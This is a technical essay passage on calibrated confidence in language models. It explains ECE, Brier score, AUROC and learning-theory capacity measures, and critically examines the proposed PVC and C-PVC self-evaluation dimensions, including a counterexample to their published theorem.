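# Learning-theory bounds and calibrated confidence in language models

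## What calibration is and what capacity measures do

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting, where it should rain on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and has since spread to medicine and machine learning. Language models write false answers as fluently as true ones, so a reliable confidence figure would show readers which answers need checking.

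Statistical learning theory studies mathematically how much anyone can infer from a finite sample. Its central quantity is capacity, which measures how rich a set of candidate predictors is. Theorists use capacity to bound how far results on a sample can differ from the truth. For yes/no predictors, capacity also determines which sets are learnable at all. It is much less clear whether some capacity measure could determine how well a language model can state its own chances of being right, and a good part of the difficulty is already visible in the definitions.

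### Three ways to read confidence

Take a question from some distribution $D$ of questions. The model gives an answer with a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1, and a grader records $z=1$ if the answer is right and $z=0$ if it is wrong. The model is calibrated on $D$ if

$$\Pr(z=1 \mid c=p)=p$$

for every confidence level $p$ that occurs. The same definition serves for any probabilistic predictor. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2022), in *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration*, illustrate it with patients: of those whose predicted risk of heart disease is 10%, exactly 10% should have it.

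The definition does not specify how $c$ is obtained. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods of getting a confidence from a language model, and these methods fall into three families.

**Token probability.** A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probabilities of the tokens in an answer can be combined into a confidence in that answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses their geometric mean, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely for being long. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6.

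**Sampled confidence** is the share of repeated samples in which the model gives its most frequent answer. If ten runs on the capital of Australia produce "Canberra" seven times and "Sydney" three times, the model's answer is Canberra and its sampled confidence is 0.7.

**Stated confidence** is a number the model writes in its answer as its probability of being right. Getting it takes one run and requires no access to the model's internals.

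"The model's confidence" always refers to a model together with a way of measuring its confidence, and the choice of measure matters a good deal. Kim and Kang held the answers of five open models fixed and varied only the text before them. The average token probability was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Stated confidence can also conflict with the choices a model makes. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also let the models choose between answering and passing, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass. Passing gives a higher expected score only when the chance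 of being right is below two thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

### Measures of calibration and discrimination

The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\Pr(z=1\mid c)-c\,\bigr|.$$

Few answers in a test share exactly the same confidence, and in general no finite sample suffices to estimate this quantity. Practitioners therefore sort the $n$ answers into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compute

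$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{binned}}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ answers with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and mean confidence $\mathrm{conf}_b$.

The Brier score works answer by answer. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (c_i-z_i)^2.$$

If the true chance of being right is $p$ and the model reports $c$, the expected score is $p(1-p)+(c-p)^2$, which is lowest at $c=p$. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probability. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also proper.

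Discrimination is a separate matter: how well does confidence rank correct answers above wrong ones? The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Draw one correct answer at random, with confidence $c^+$, and one wrong answer, with confidence $c^-$. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(c^+>c^-)+\tfrac12\Pr(c^+=c^-).$$

AUROC is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for an uninformative one. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence doesn't change it.

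Theorists often prefer smooth calibration error to ECE, because ECE can jump. Błasiok and colleagues give a small example with two equally common cases, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. A predictor that gives both 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. Change the predictions to 0.49 and 0.51, and ECE leaps from 0 to 0.49, although the predictor has hardly changed and has, if anything, improved. Smooth calibration error avoids the leap:

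$$\mathrm{smCE}=\sup_{w}\;\mathbb{E}\,[\,w(c)\,(z-c)\,].$$

The supremum runs over all 1-Lipschitz functions $w$ from $[0,1]$ to $[-1,1]$, meaning that $w$ never changes by more than its argument does. The function $w$ can be read as a guess at where the predictor is too low (positive $w$) and where it is too high (negative $w$). Without the Lipschitz condition, the formula would give ECE again. The condition limits the difference between $w(0.49)$ and $w(0.51)$ to at most 0.02, so the error in the example is 0.0049.

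### A model that always says 70%

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 700 right, and gives every answer a confidence of 70%. All the answers fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.70, so the ECE is zero. The smooth calibration error is also zero. The AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie.

The same 1,000 answers could come with different confidence levels. A two-level model assigns 90% confidence to 600 answers, 540 of them correct, and 40% to the other 400, 160 of them correct. An overconfident model splits the answers the same way but assigns 99% and 95%.

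| Model | Confidences | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 throughout | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| Two-level | 0.90 and 0.40 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.79 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.274 | 0.276 | 0.79 |

The constant model ties for the lowest ECE, but the overconfident model's confidences carry more information about which answers are correct. Someone with a few graded answers could correct those confidences by reading every 99% as 90% and every 95% as 40%. Changing each confidence by a fixed function of that confidence alone is called post-processing. It cannot help the constant model, because every answer would still have the same confidence as every other.

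The Brier score does differ between the two models. It equals a calibration term minus a resolution term plus the variance of the outcomes. Resolution measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy. The score is $0-0+0.21=0.21$ for the constant model and $0-0.06+0.21=0.15$ for the two-level model.

Replacing a classifier's top probability with its overall accuracy brings ECE to zero, though *JUCAL* (2026) describes this modification as "absurd". Milder versions of the effect appear in real measurements. On 842 questions for which they had every kind of confidence, Ghosh and colleagues found a lower ECE for stated confidence (0.037) than for sampled confidence (0.070). But stated confidence had only half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064) and a worse Brier score. The stated confidences clustered near the models' overall accuracy of 28%, much as the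 constant model's do.

To be perfectly calibrated on a distribution of questions, a model needs to learn only one number, its average accuracy on them, which it can then report as its confidence in every answer. Calibration alone therefore requires very little capacity.

### Classes, shattering and dimension

A hypothesis class is the set of predictors that a learning algorithm can choose from. One example is the class of predictors that always give the same confidence, with one predictor for each number between 0 and 1. The functions that a neural network can compute with different weights form a much larger class.

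The size of the class matters because learning picks its predictor after seeing the sample. For a predictor fixed in advance, class size is irrelevant and Hoeffding's inequality applies. It states that, for a quantity between 0 and 1, the average over $n$ independent draws differs from the true average by $\varepsilon$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. With 1,000 draws and $\varepsilon=0.05$ that is 1.3%. This guarantee doesn't hold when the choice of predictor depends on the same draws. The survey *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes an extreme case, a predictor that has memorised the label of every training point and outputs 1 everywhere else. Its training error is zero, but in the survey's example it errs on half of all new points.

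The standard remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that sample averages are close to true averages for every predictor in the class at once, including whichever one the learner picks. For a class of $M$ predictors, adding up the failure probabilities gives $2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$, so the sample needs to grow only with the logarithm of $M$. For an infinite class of yes/no predictors, the bound depends instead on how many different labellings of $n$ given inputs the class can produce, which is at most $2^n$.

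A class of functions shatters a set of inputs if it can produce every possible binary labeling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. A simple example is the class of abstention rules that answer when confidence is at least $t$ and otherwise abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the question to someone else. Each value of $t$ gives one member of the class.

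- Take one question with confidence 0.6. The rule with $t=0.5$ answers it and the rule with $t=0.7$ abstains, so the class shatters a single question.
- Take two questions with confidences 0.4 and 0.8. Some threshold answers both, some threshold answers only the second, and some threshold answers neither. No threshold answers the first and abstains on the second.

The same obstacle arises for any pair of questions, so the VC dimension is 1. On 20 questions, these rules can produce at most 21 of the 1,048,576 possible labellings. In general, a class of VC dimension $d$ produces at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings on $n\ge d$ inputs, which grows far more slowly than $2^n$.

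The VC dimension often rises with the number of parameters, but it does not count them. *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) gives the standard counterexample, the curves $\sin(\alpha x)$, which have a single parameter $\alpha$ but infinite VC dimension.

Confidences are real numbers, so they call for the fat-shattering dimension. Fix a margin $\gamma>0$. A class $\gamma$-shatters the inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ if there are thresholds $r_1,\dots,r_n$ such that, for every way of marking the inputs high or low, some member $f$ of the class has $f(x_i)\ge r_i+\gamma$ on all the high ones and $f(x_i)\le r_i-\gamma$ on all the low ones. The dimension at scale $\gamma$ is the size of the largest such set. (Some authors write $\gamma/2$ where this definition has $\gamma$.)

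The class of constant confidences has fat-shattering dimension 1 at every margin $\gamma$ up to 0.5. It shatters one question with $r=0.5$, because the constants 0 and 1 clear any such margin. It cannot shatter two questions, because marking the first high and the second low requires $r_2\ge r_1+2\gamma$, while the opposite marking requires $r_1\ge r_2+2\gamma$, and these cannot both hold. The class also contains a perfectly calibrated predictor for every distribution of questions.

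Rademacher complexity takes a different route and asks how well a class can fit pure noise. Toss a fair coin for each of $n$ sampled inputs to get signs $\sigma_i=\pm1$, and compute

$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{F})=\mathbb{E}\,\sup_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(x_i).$$

For the constant confidences and $n=1{,}000$, this complexity is about 0.013. For the class of all functions into $[0,1]$, it is 0.5 if the sampled questions are all different, because some function outputs 1 where the coin came up positive and 0 elsewhere. Unlike VC dimension, this complexity depends on the distribution of the inputs. If $D$ contained only one question, each function would give only one confidence, so the class of all functions would be equivalent to the constants and its complexity would also be about 0.013.

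### What a capacity bound promises

For yes/no predictors, a class has the uniform convergence property exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, the largest gap between sample error and true error anywhere in the class is then at most

$$C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant $C$. Up to that constant the rate is the best possible for the worst distribution. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform convergence at optimal rate and scale*, proved the counterpart for real-valued predictors in October 2026: the same order of sample size is enough when $d$ is the fat-shattering dimension at scale $\gamma$, at the price of an extra error of $2\gamma$. (They define the dimension with $\gamma/2$, so in their notation the extra error is $\gamma$.)

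For $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.032, which gives only the bound's order of magnitude. The older bound in *Statistical Learning Theory*, which has explicit constants and an extra logarithm, is about 0.19 for the same class at $\delta=0.05$. Halving the root requires four times the data. Once $d$ is as large as $n$, the root reaches 1 and the bound excludes nothing, because no error rate exceeds 1. Sterkenburg concedes that the theory seems ill equipped to explain why deep neural networks do well on new data, but leaves open whether its core components will still play an essential role in newer theory.

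The guarantee is strong because it holds for any distribution and for every predictor in the class, including the worst. A deployed language model, however, is a single predictor with fixed weights, so anyone can estimate its accuracy by grading it on fresh questions and applying Hoeffding's inequality, which does not depend on $d$. With 10,000 questions, the margin of error at 95% certainty is 0.014. Capacity matters again when someone uses the same graded answers both to choose among predictors and to evaluate the one chosen, for instance by fitting a post-processing map and then reporting how well calibrated the result is.

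A single predictor has no capacity of its own. The predictor that always outputs 70% belongs to the class of constant functions, whose fat-shattering dimension is 1, and also to the class of all functions into $[0,1]$, whose dimension is infinite if there are infinitely many possible questions. Sterkenburg makes the same point about simplicity, which in learning theory is a property of classes and never of their individual members.

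### Calibration depends on the questions

Calibration describes an individual predictor, but only relative to a distribution. If the constant model, which always reports 70% confidence, gets 40% of a harder set of questions right, its ECE rises from 0 to 0.30 although the model has not changed.

Real models show the same dependence. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalises miscalibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on the mathematics benchmark MinervaMath than on the easier Math500, but its mean stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. So even after this training, the model can't be equally well calibrated on both. *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering* (2025) reports that twelve models were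 also markedly worse calibrated on questions tied to a particular language and its culture than on general ones.

One can also hold the questions fixed and let the model change. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, using successive training snapshots of open models. For Jeopardy questions, they measured confidence as the total probability that the model Marin 8B gave to its top answer, summed over the different wordings a search had found. This confidence had an AUROC of 0.886, nearly equal to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the snapshots being tested. On the questions that one snapshot got right and another got wrong, its AUROC was 0.760, compared with 0.825 for the estimator. Their explanation is that many confidence functions are well calibrated on any one snapshot, but only some of them follow what the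 model knows. If that is right, good calibration on a single test is weak evidence of which function the model has learned.

Calibration depends on the distribution of questions and correct answers, while VC dimension and fat-shattering dimension do not. Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of inputs, but it replaces the grades with random signs, so it doesn't depend on which answers are right either. None of these measures can determine by itself whether a model is calibrated, so any theory that connects capacity to calibration must also account for the distribution of questions and correct answers. One proposal, a "probabilistic VC dimension" for models that evaluate their own answers, changes the capacity measure. Some proofs about pretrained models start from the data instead, for example from the singleton rate, the fraction of training examples of a given kind of fact whose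 fact appears exactly once.

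## A VC dimension for self-evaluation

The probabilistic VC dimension (PVC) is a proposed measure of a language model's capacity for judging its own answers. It appeared in *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?*, a 2025 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, along with C-PVC, a stricter version that adds a calibration condition. Woo, Wang and colleagues claim much less for both measures in a November 2026 revision, *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*.

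In their test, a model writes two solutions to a question. It then sees them in random order, picks the one it judges better and states its confidence in that choice. Three larger language models vote on which solution really is better. This makes self-evaluation a yes/no prediction, the kind of problem VC dimension was designed for, with label 1 if the first solution is better and 0 if the second is.

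VC dimension is defined for a class of predictors. Woo and colleagues get such a class by holding a language model's weights fixed and varying the prompt and the random sampling of the output. Each prompt gives one predictor $f$. Because the model samples its answers, $f$ outputs 1 on an input $x$ with some probability $q_f(x)$ and 0 otherwise.

### The two definitions

Fix an accuracy threshold $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. $\mathrm{PVC}_\gamma(\mathcal F)$ is the largest $d$ for which there are inputs $x_1,\dots,x_d$ such that, for every labelling $(y_1^*,\dots,y_d^*)$ of them with zeros and ones, some predictor $f$ in the class $\mathcal F$ satisfies

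$$\Pr(f(x_i)=y_i^*)\ge\gamma\qquad\text{for all } i.$$

For C-PVC, each predictor also reports a confidence $\hat p_f(x)$ in its choice, and there is a tolerance $\tau$. The predictor that fits a labelling must now satisfy a further condition on every input:

$$\bigl|\hat p_f(x_i)-\Pr(f(x_i)=y_i^*)\bigr|\le\tau.$$

Suppose there are only two questions, A and B, and four prompts.

| Prompt | Chance of output 1 on A | Chance of output 1 on B | Labelling it fits best | Lower chance of agreement |
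|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1, 1 | 0.80 |
| P2 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 1, 0 | 0.70 |
| P3 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0, 1 | 0.75 |
| P4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0, 0 | 0.75 |

Each of the four labellings has a prompt that agrees with it on each question with probability at least 0.70, so $\mathrm{PVC}_{0.7}=2$. At $\gamma=0.75$, no prompt produces the labelling 1, 0 reliably enough, because P2 is the only prompt whose more likely labels are 1 for question A and 0 for question B, and it gives label 0 on B only 70% of the time. Question A alone still meets the threshold, since P1 gives it label 1 and P4 gives it label 0, each with probability 0.90. PVC is therefore 1 for thresholds above 0.70 and up to 0.90, and 0 for higher thresholds.

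If the model instead states a confidence of 0.95 for every prompt and $\gamma$ stays at 0.7, the largest mismatch is 0.25, for P2 on question B. With $\tau=0.25$, C-PVC is 2, the same as PVC. With $\tau=0.1$, only question A still counts, so C-PVC is 1. With $\tau=0.04$, no question counts, because the smallest mismatch is 0.05.

Woo and colleagues prove that raising $\gamma$ never raises PVC, which equals the ordinary VC dimension at $\gamma=1$. They also prove that lowering $\tau$ never raises C-PVC, which never exceeds PVC. Both results follow from the definitions, since a stricter condition can only rule predictors out. The inequalities therefore hold for any data, so experiments can't test them, although an earlier version of the paper described its experiments as validating the proposition.

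### What PVC measures

For $\gamma$ above 1/2, PVC is a restricted form of the fat-shattering dimension. Giving label 1 with probability at least $\gamma$ means $q_f(x)\ge\tfrac12+(\gamma-\tfrac12)$, and giving label 0 with probability at least $\gamma$ means $q_f(x)\le\tfrac12-(\gamma-\tfrac12)$. This is fat-shattering with margin $\gamma-\tfrac12$ and every threshold fixed at 1/2. The usual definition lets each input have its own threshold, so PVC is at most the fat-shattering dimension at that margin.

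The PVC dimension can be much smaller than the fat-shattering dimension. *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) compares free thresholds with a common one, using functions on a line that only rise or only fall. These functions shatter at most two points with a common threshold, because they cannot go high, low and high again. With free thresholds, the number of points grows like one over the margin. At margin 0.1, for instance, thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 let rising functions shatter five points. So this class has $\mathrm{PVC}_{0.6}=2$ and a fat-shattering dimension of at least 5 at the matching margin.

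The definition is not useful when $\gamma$ is at or below 1/2. A predictor that ignores the question and flips a fair coin agrees with any label half the time, so it fits every labelling of every set of inputs. A class containing only this predictor therefore has infinite PVC if there are infinitely many questions. The predictor also meets the calibration condition at any tolerance by reporting 0.5.

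Above 1/2 there is another way to read PVC, and it leads to a real guarantee. Let a predictor's output count as 1 where $q_f(x)\ge\gamma$, as 0 where $q_f(x)\le1-\gamma$, and as "don't know" in between. PVC is then the VC dimension of a class of partial predictors, which Aden-Ali and colleagues also study. They prove that if some member of such a class gives the right label on every question, and never "don't know", a learner with $n$ labelled examples can reach an error of at most

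$$9.64\left(\frac{d}{n}+\frac1n\ln\frac2\delta\right)$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the partial class. For $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$ the bound is 1.3%. The learner has to combine members of the class in a particular way, since simply choosing the one that fits the sample best can fail in this setting. The result shows that finite PVC can make the right labels learnable. It doesn't say how accurately the model judges its answers under any given prompt, or whether its confidence is calibrated.

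### Arbitrary labels and honest reports

The labellings in the definition don't have to be correct. Ten questions have 1,024 possible labellings, only one of which is correct, and a class shatters the ten questions only if it can also produce the other 1,023 confidently. A model that picked the better solution whatever the prompt would have a PVC of 0 at every $\gamma$ above 1/2, because no prompt would make it give the opposite label.

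A suggestible model would score much higher. Suppose the allowed prompts include instructions such as "choose the first solution on question A and the second on question B", and the model follows them on each question with probability 0.9. Its $\mathrm{PVC}_{0.9}$ is then at least the number of questions that fit in a prompt, even though it hasn't evaluated any of the solutions. Unless something restricts the prompts, PVC measures how far they can steer the model's choices.

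The calibration condition compares the report with the chance of agreeing with the arbitrary label, so it still doesn't depend on which answers are true. Suppose each predictor may report its own probability of agreement. For $\gamma$ above 1/2, any predictor that fits a labelling gives the required label more often than the other, so it can report this probability by reporting how often it gives its more frequent answer. The mismatch is then zero for every input and every labelling, and C-PVC equals PVC at every tolerance, including $\tau=0$. In the example, P2 would report 0.85 on question A and 0.70 on question B instead of 0.95 on both.

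Sampled confidence estimates this report. A model that chose the worse solution in nine runs out of ten would have a sampled confidence of 0.9 and would satisfy the condition for the label it kept choosing, even though it was right only 10% of the time. So C-PVC can fall below PVC only when something limits the reports. Stated confidence is often limited in this way. For the small Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues tested, it was 90 or more in most replies. C-PVC then reflects a mismatch between a model's stated confidence and how consistently it chooses, which is worth knowing but is not miscalibration in the usual sense.

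### The original guarantee

*Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* described PVC and C-PVC as "yielding sample complexity bounds and generalization guarantees comparable to traditional VC theory". In the essay *Reliable Reasoning Requires More Than Accuracy*, lead author Jae Oh Woo wrote that the usual $\sqrt{d/n}$ rate of convergence carries over, with PVC or C-PVC in place of the VC dimension. If that were right, a measured PVC would show how many test questions are enough for a model's score to be close to its true ability, for all prompts at once.

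The earlier version of Woo and colleagues' paper put the sample size at

$$m\ge\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d+\ln\frac1\delta\right),$$

where $d$ is the PVC, $\varepsilon$ the largest allowed gap between sample and true error rates, and $C$ an unspecified constant. With $d=5$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, and with $C$ set to 1 as in their calculations, this comes to about 800 questions. The proof began from the correct fact that PVC is at most the fat-shattering dimension. It then took a bound that requires an upper limit on the fat-shattering dimension and put PVC in its place. But PVC is a lower limit, and a lower limit is no use here, because the true dimension may be far larger.

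The fat-shattering dimension can be infinite even when PVC is 0. One example is the class of all predictors whose probability of outputting 1 is either 0.9 or 1.0 on each of infinitely many questions. No predictor in this class gives label 0 a probability above 0.1, so PVC is 0 for every $\gamma$ above 1/2. Yet with thresholds of 0.95 and a margin of 0.05, which matches the margin at $\gamma=0.55$, the class fat-shatters any number of questions.

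The revision acknowledges that a lower bound gives no guarantee, and its Theorem 1 assumes the missing limit. It considers two classes of functions derived from the predictors. One holds the functions that give each predictor's chance of agreeing with the reference label $y$, and the other holds the differences between reported confidence and that chance:

$$x\mapsto\Pr(f(x)=y),\qquad x\mapsto\hat p_f(x)-\Pr(f(x)=y).$$

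Suppose that $\alpha=\gamma-\tau-\tfrac12$ is positive and that both classes have fat-shattering dimension at most $d$ at scale $\alpha$. By the theorem, if the sample has the size given above, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average agreement on the sample is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value for all predictors at once. A corresponding bound holds for the differences.

The revision no longer takes $d$ from PVC or C-PVC. Woo and colleagues also do not derive a limit for real language models. Their earlier version cited a proof that fat-shattering dimension is finite for simpler neural networks with bounded weights, but only conjectured that it is finite for Transformers, the architecture of nearly all large language models. The revision does not attempt that analysis.

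### The scale in Theorem 1

Even if its assumption holds, Theorem 1 is false as stated because it measures capacity at the wrong scale. Alon, Ben-David and colleagues proved in *Scale-sensitive Dimensions, Uniform Convergence, and Learnability* (1997) that a bounded class has uniform convergence exactly when its capacity is finite at every scale. Finite capacity at one scale is not enough, because a class may look simple at a coarse scale and still fit a sample in finer detail.

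The sharper bound that Woo and colleagues rely on comes from Colomboni, Esposito and Paudice (2023), in *An Improved Uniform Convergence Bound with Fat-Shattering Dimension*. For functions with values between 0 and 1, the required sample size is

$$m\ge\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\mathrm{fat}_{c\varepsilon}(\mathcal F)+\ln\frac1\delta\right).$$

The scale $c\varepsilon$ shrinks with the allowed deviation $\varepsilon$. Colomboni and colleagues removed a squared logarithm from an older bound that used the scale $\varepsilon/5$. In Theorem 1, the scale stays at $\alpha$ however small $\varepsilon$ becomes.

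The class with values 0.9 and 1.0 shows that this matters. Set $\gamma=0.9$ and $\tau=0.1$, so that $\alpha=0.3$. Let the reference label be 1 on every question, so that a predictor's chance of agreement equals its chance of outputting 1, and let each predictor report that chance. Then the differences are all zero. The agreement functions cannot shatter a single question at scale 0.3, because that requires two values at least 0.6 apart and theirs differ by only 0.1. Both dimensions are therefore 0, and the assumption holds with $d=0$.

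For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, Theorem 1 would then require about $1{,}200\,C$ questions. But suppose the questions come from a continuous distribution, so that any finite set has probability zero. For any sample, some predictor in the class has a value of 1.0 on the sampled questions and 0.9 on all others. Its average is 1.0 on the sample and 0.9 over the distribution. This gap of 0.1 is twice the theorem's bound of $\varepsilon$, however large the sample is.

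No other condition in Woo and colleagues' proof excludes this case. The proof assumes only that the functions are bounded and measurable, which ensures that their averages exist, and these functions are both. Colomboni and colleagues also assume, for convenience, that the class is countable, but this doesn't exclude the case either. If the questions are points on the line from 0 to 1, the functions that equal 1.0 on finitely many intervals with rational endpoints and 0.9 elsewhere form a countable class. Sufficiently short intervals around the sampled questions still produce a gap as close to 0.1 as one likes.

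There are at least three ways to repair the theorem:

- Assume a limit on capacity at scale $c\varepsilon$ instead of $\alpha$. The result is then correct, but the assumption is stronger and the thresholds $\gamma$ and $\tau$ drop out of it.
- Keep the scale at $\alpha$ and accept a larger error. The theorem by Alon, Hanneke and colleagues allows this at the price of an extra error of $2\alpha$, which is 0.6 in the example. The price rises as the standard for self-evaluation becomes stricter. With $\gamma$ near 1 and $\tau$ near 0, the extra error is close to 1 and the bound excludes nothing.
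- Limit the prompts. If they have at most 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the sampling settings are fixed, the class is finite, and the bound for finite classes applies without any fat-shattering dimension. For $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$ it requires about 231,000 questions.

The last calculation also shows that the counterexample doesn't describe one language model with short prompts. A guarantee does exist for that case, but it differs from the one in Theorem 1 and requires many more questions than testing a single prompt fixed in advance. For a single fixed prompt, Hoeffding's inequality gives the same precision with only about 740 questions.

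### From dimension to count

Woo and colleagues do not compute the PVC they define, because a set of $n$ questions has $2^n$ labellings, which soon become impossible to check, and estimates of accuracy on a single question are noisy. Instead, they treat each category of questions, such as algebra or geometry, as one input. The measured PVC at $\gamma$ is the number of categories in which the model's choices agree with the judges' verdicts at a rate of at least $\gamma$. The measured C-PVC counts only those categories in which the model's average stated confidence is also within $\tau$ of the agreement rate.

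This count can be above or below the true PVC, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Eight categories have 256 possible labellings, and the count checks only the judges' labelling. A model that agrees with the judges in all eight categories under one fixed prompt scores 8, but that predictor alone has a PVC of 0 for $\gamma$ above 1/2. Conversely, a model that could be steered into every labelling might score 0 under the prompt the testers used.

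The count's one advantage over the defined dimension for judging a model is that it uses labels meant to be true. This change of labels, more than the averaging, makes the count a measure of self-evaluation. It also makes the count an ordinary test score with a pass mark for each category.

Woo and colleagues accept most of this in their revised abstract, where they call the scores "empirical evaluation proxies, not literal VC-dimension estimates", though they still describe them as motivated by VC theory. One reason they give is that the scores count categories, so they can't exceed the number of categories, whatever the capacity of the underlying predictors. They also no longer treat the sample sizes computed from the scores as guarantees, and use them only to compare models. However, an appendix to the revision still describes agreement within a category as a "valid and robust estimate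 of expressive capacity".

The calibration part of the count can also miss errors, because it compares averages over a whole category. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 algebra questions and chooses correctly on 30 of them, then states 60% on another 50 and chooses correctly on 45. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the category passes at $\gamma=0.75$ with a tolerance of zero. But the stated confidence is off by 30 points at both levels, and the AUROC is only 0.30 because the model is more confident where it is less accurate.

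## Testing thirteen models with the VC-inspired scores

In the revised version of their paper, Woo and colleagues applied their category counts to thirteen open models, including Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The original version, *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?*, covered eleven smaller models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It reported that models that evaluate themselves better are worse calibrated, and that JiuZhang3.0-7B, a model trained for mathematics, was the best calibrated. The revision rates JiuZhang much less favorably. The published numbers are detailed enough to check both readings, and they support neither reading well.

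### The protocol

The models took the test from the previous section, in which each model chooses between two of its own solutions. One prompt asks for an expert, step-by-step solution, and the other asks for an alternative and creative approach. Neither prompt asks for mistakes, so any difference in quality arises naturally. The model chooses without access to the correct answer and gives a confidence from 0 to 100. The reference label is the majority vote of a jury made up of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Amazon Nova Premier and DeepSeek-R1, which are given the correct final answer.

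The questions come from four datasets. Woo and colleagues wrote Math-360, a set of 360 problems in eight areas of mathematics, to avoid questions that might be in the models' training data. MATH-500 is an established set of 500 problems in seven areas. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy with misleadingly phrased questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday reasoning. They drew 240 questions from each of the last two datasets, 24 in each of ten categories. Each model answered 1,340 questions, giving 17,420 predictions across the thirteen models.

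The reference label records which solution the jury preferred, not which one is correct. The criteria in the evaluation prompt are "correctness, clarity, and mathematical insight", and often both solutions may be right. In one published example, a model's two solutions for the inverse of $(3x-2)/(x+1)$ were $(-x-2)/(x-3)$ and $(x+2)/(3-x)$, which are the same function. The second solution contained an arithmetic slip in its final check, while the first only outlined the check. The model chose the first with 90% confidence and the jury agreed, so the choice counted as a success. In another example, about whether $|x^2-4|$ is one-to-one, the model chose a solution with real mathematical errors and stated 80% confidence. The scores treat both cases the same way, although only the second involves a wrong answer.

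### From choices to a volume

For each category, let $a$ be the self-evaluation accuracy, meaning the share of the model's choices that match the jury's. Let $\bar c$ be the model's average stated confidence in that category. The category calibration error is

$$e=|\bar c-a|.$$

As before, a category counts if $a\ge\gamma$ and $e\le\tau$. To avoid picking one pair of thresholds, Woo and colleagues integrate the number of qualifying categories over all pairs:

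$$V=\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \#\{\text{categories with } a\ge\gamma \text{ and } e\le\tau\}\,d\gamma\,d\tau.$$

They call this the volume under the surface. A category qualifies for every $\gamma$ up to $a$ and every $\tau$ from $e$ upwards, so it adds $a(1-e)$ to the volume. Without the calibration condition, it adds $a$.

The version without calibration is therefore the sum of the category accuracies. This matches the results for s1.1-7B on CommonsenseQA, where its accuracy was 65.2% over ten equally large categories and its published volume was 6.52.

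This also makes it possible to check the trade-off that the original version reported, which *Reliable Reasoning Requires More Than Accuracy* presented as the central empirical finding. But across the eleven models in the original results, the correlation between the volume without calibration and the reported calibration error is about −0.25, so models that chose better tended to have slightly lower calibration error. Without JiuZhang, the correlation is −0.76. The two models with the highest volumes, s1.1-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tied for the second-lowest error.

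This is unsurprising because most of these models stated around 90% confidence whatever they chose, so each additional right choice narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy. The original version also used the difference between the two volumes as a sign of poor calibration. That difference is the sum of $a\times e$ over the categories, so if two models have equal calibration errors, the more accurate one has the larger difference. A single unusual model and a measure that grows with accuracy are weak evidence for a "fundamental trade-off".

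### The positive-margin region

The revision puts most weight on a stricter score, which integrates only over the region where

$$\gamma>\tau+\tfrac12.$$

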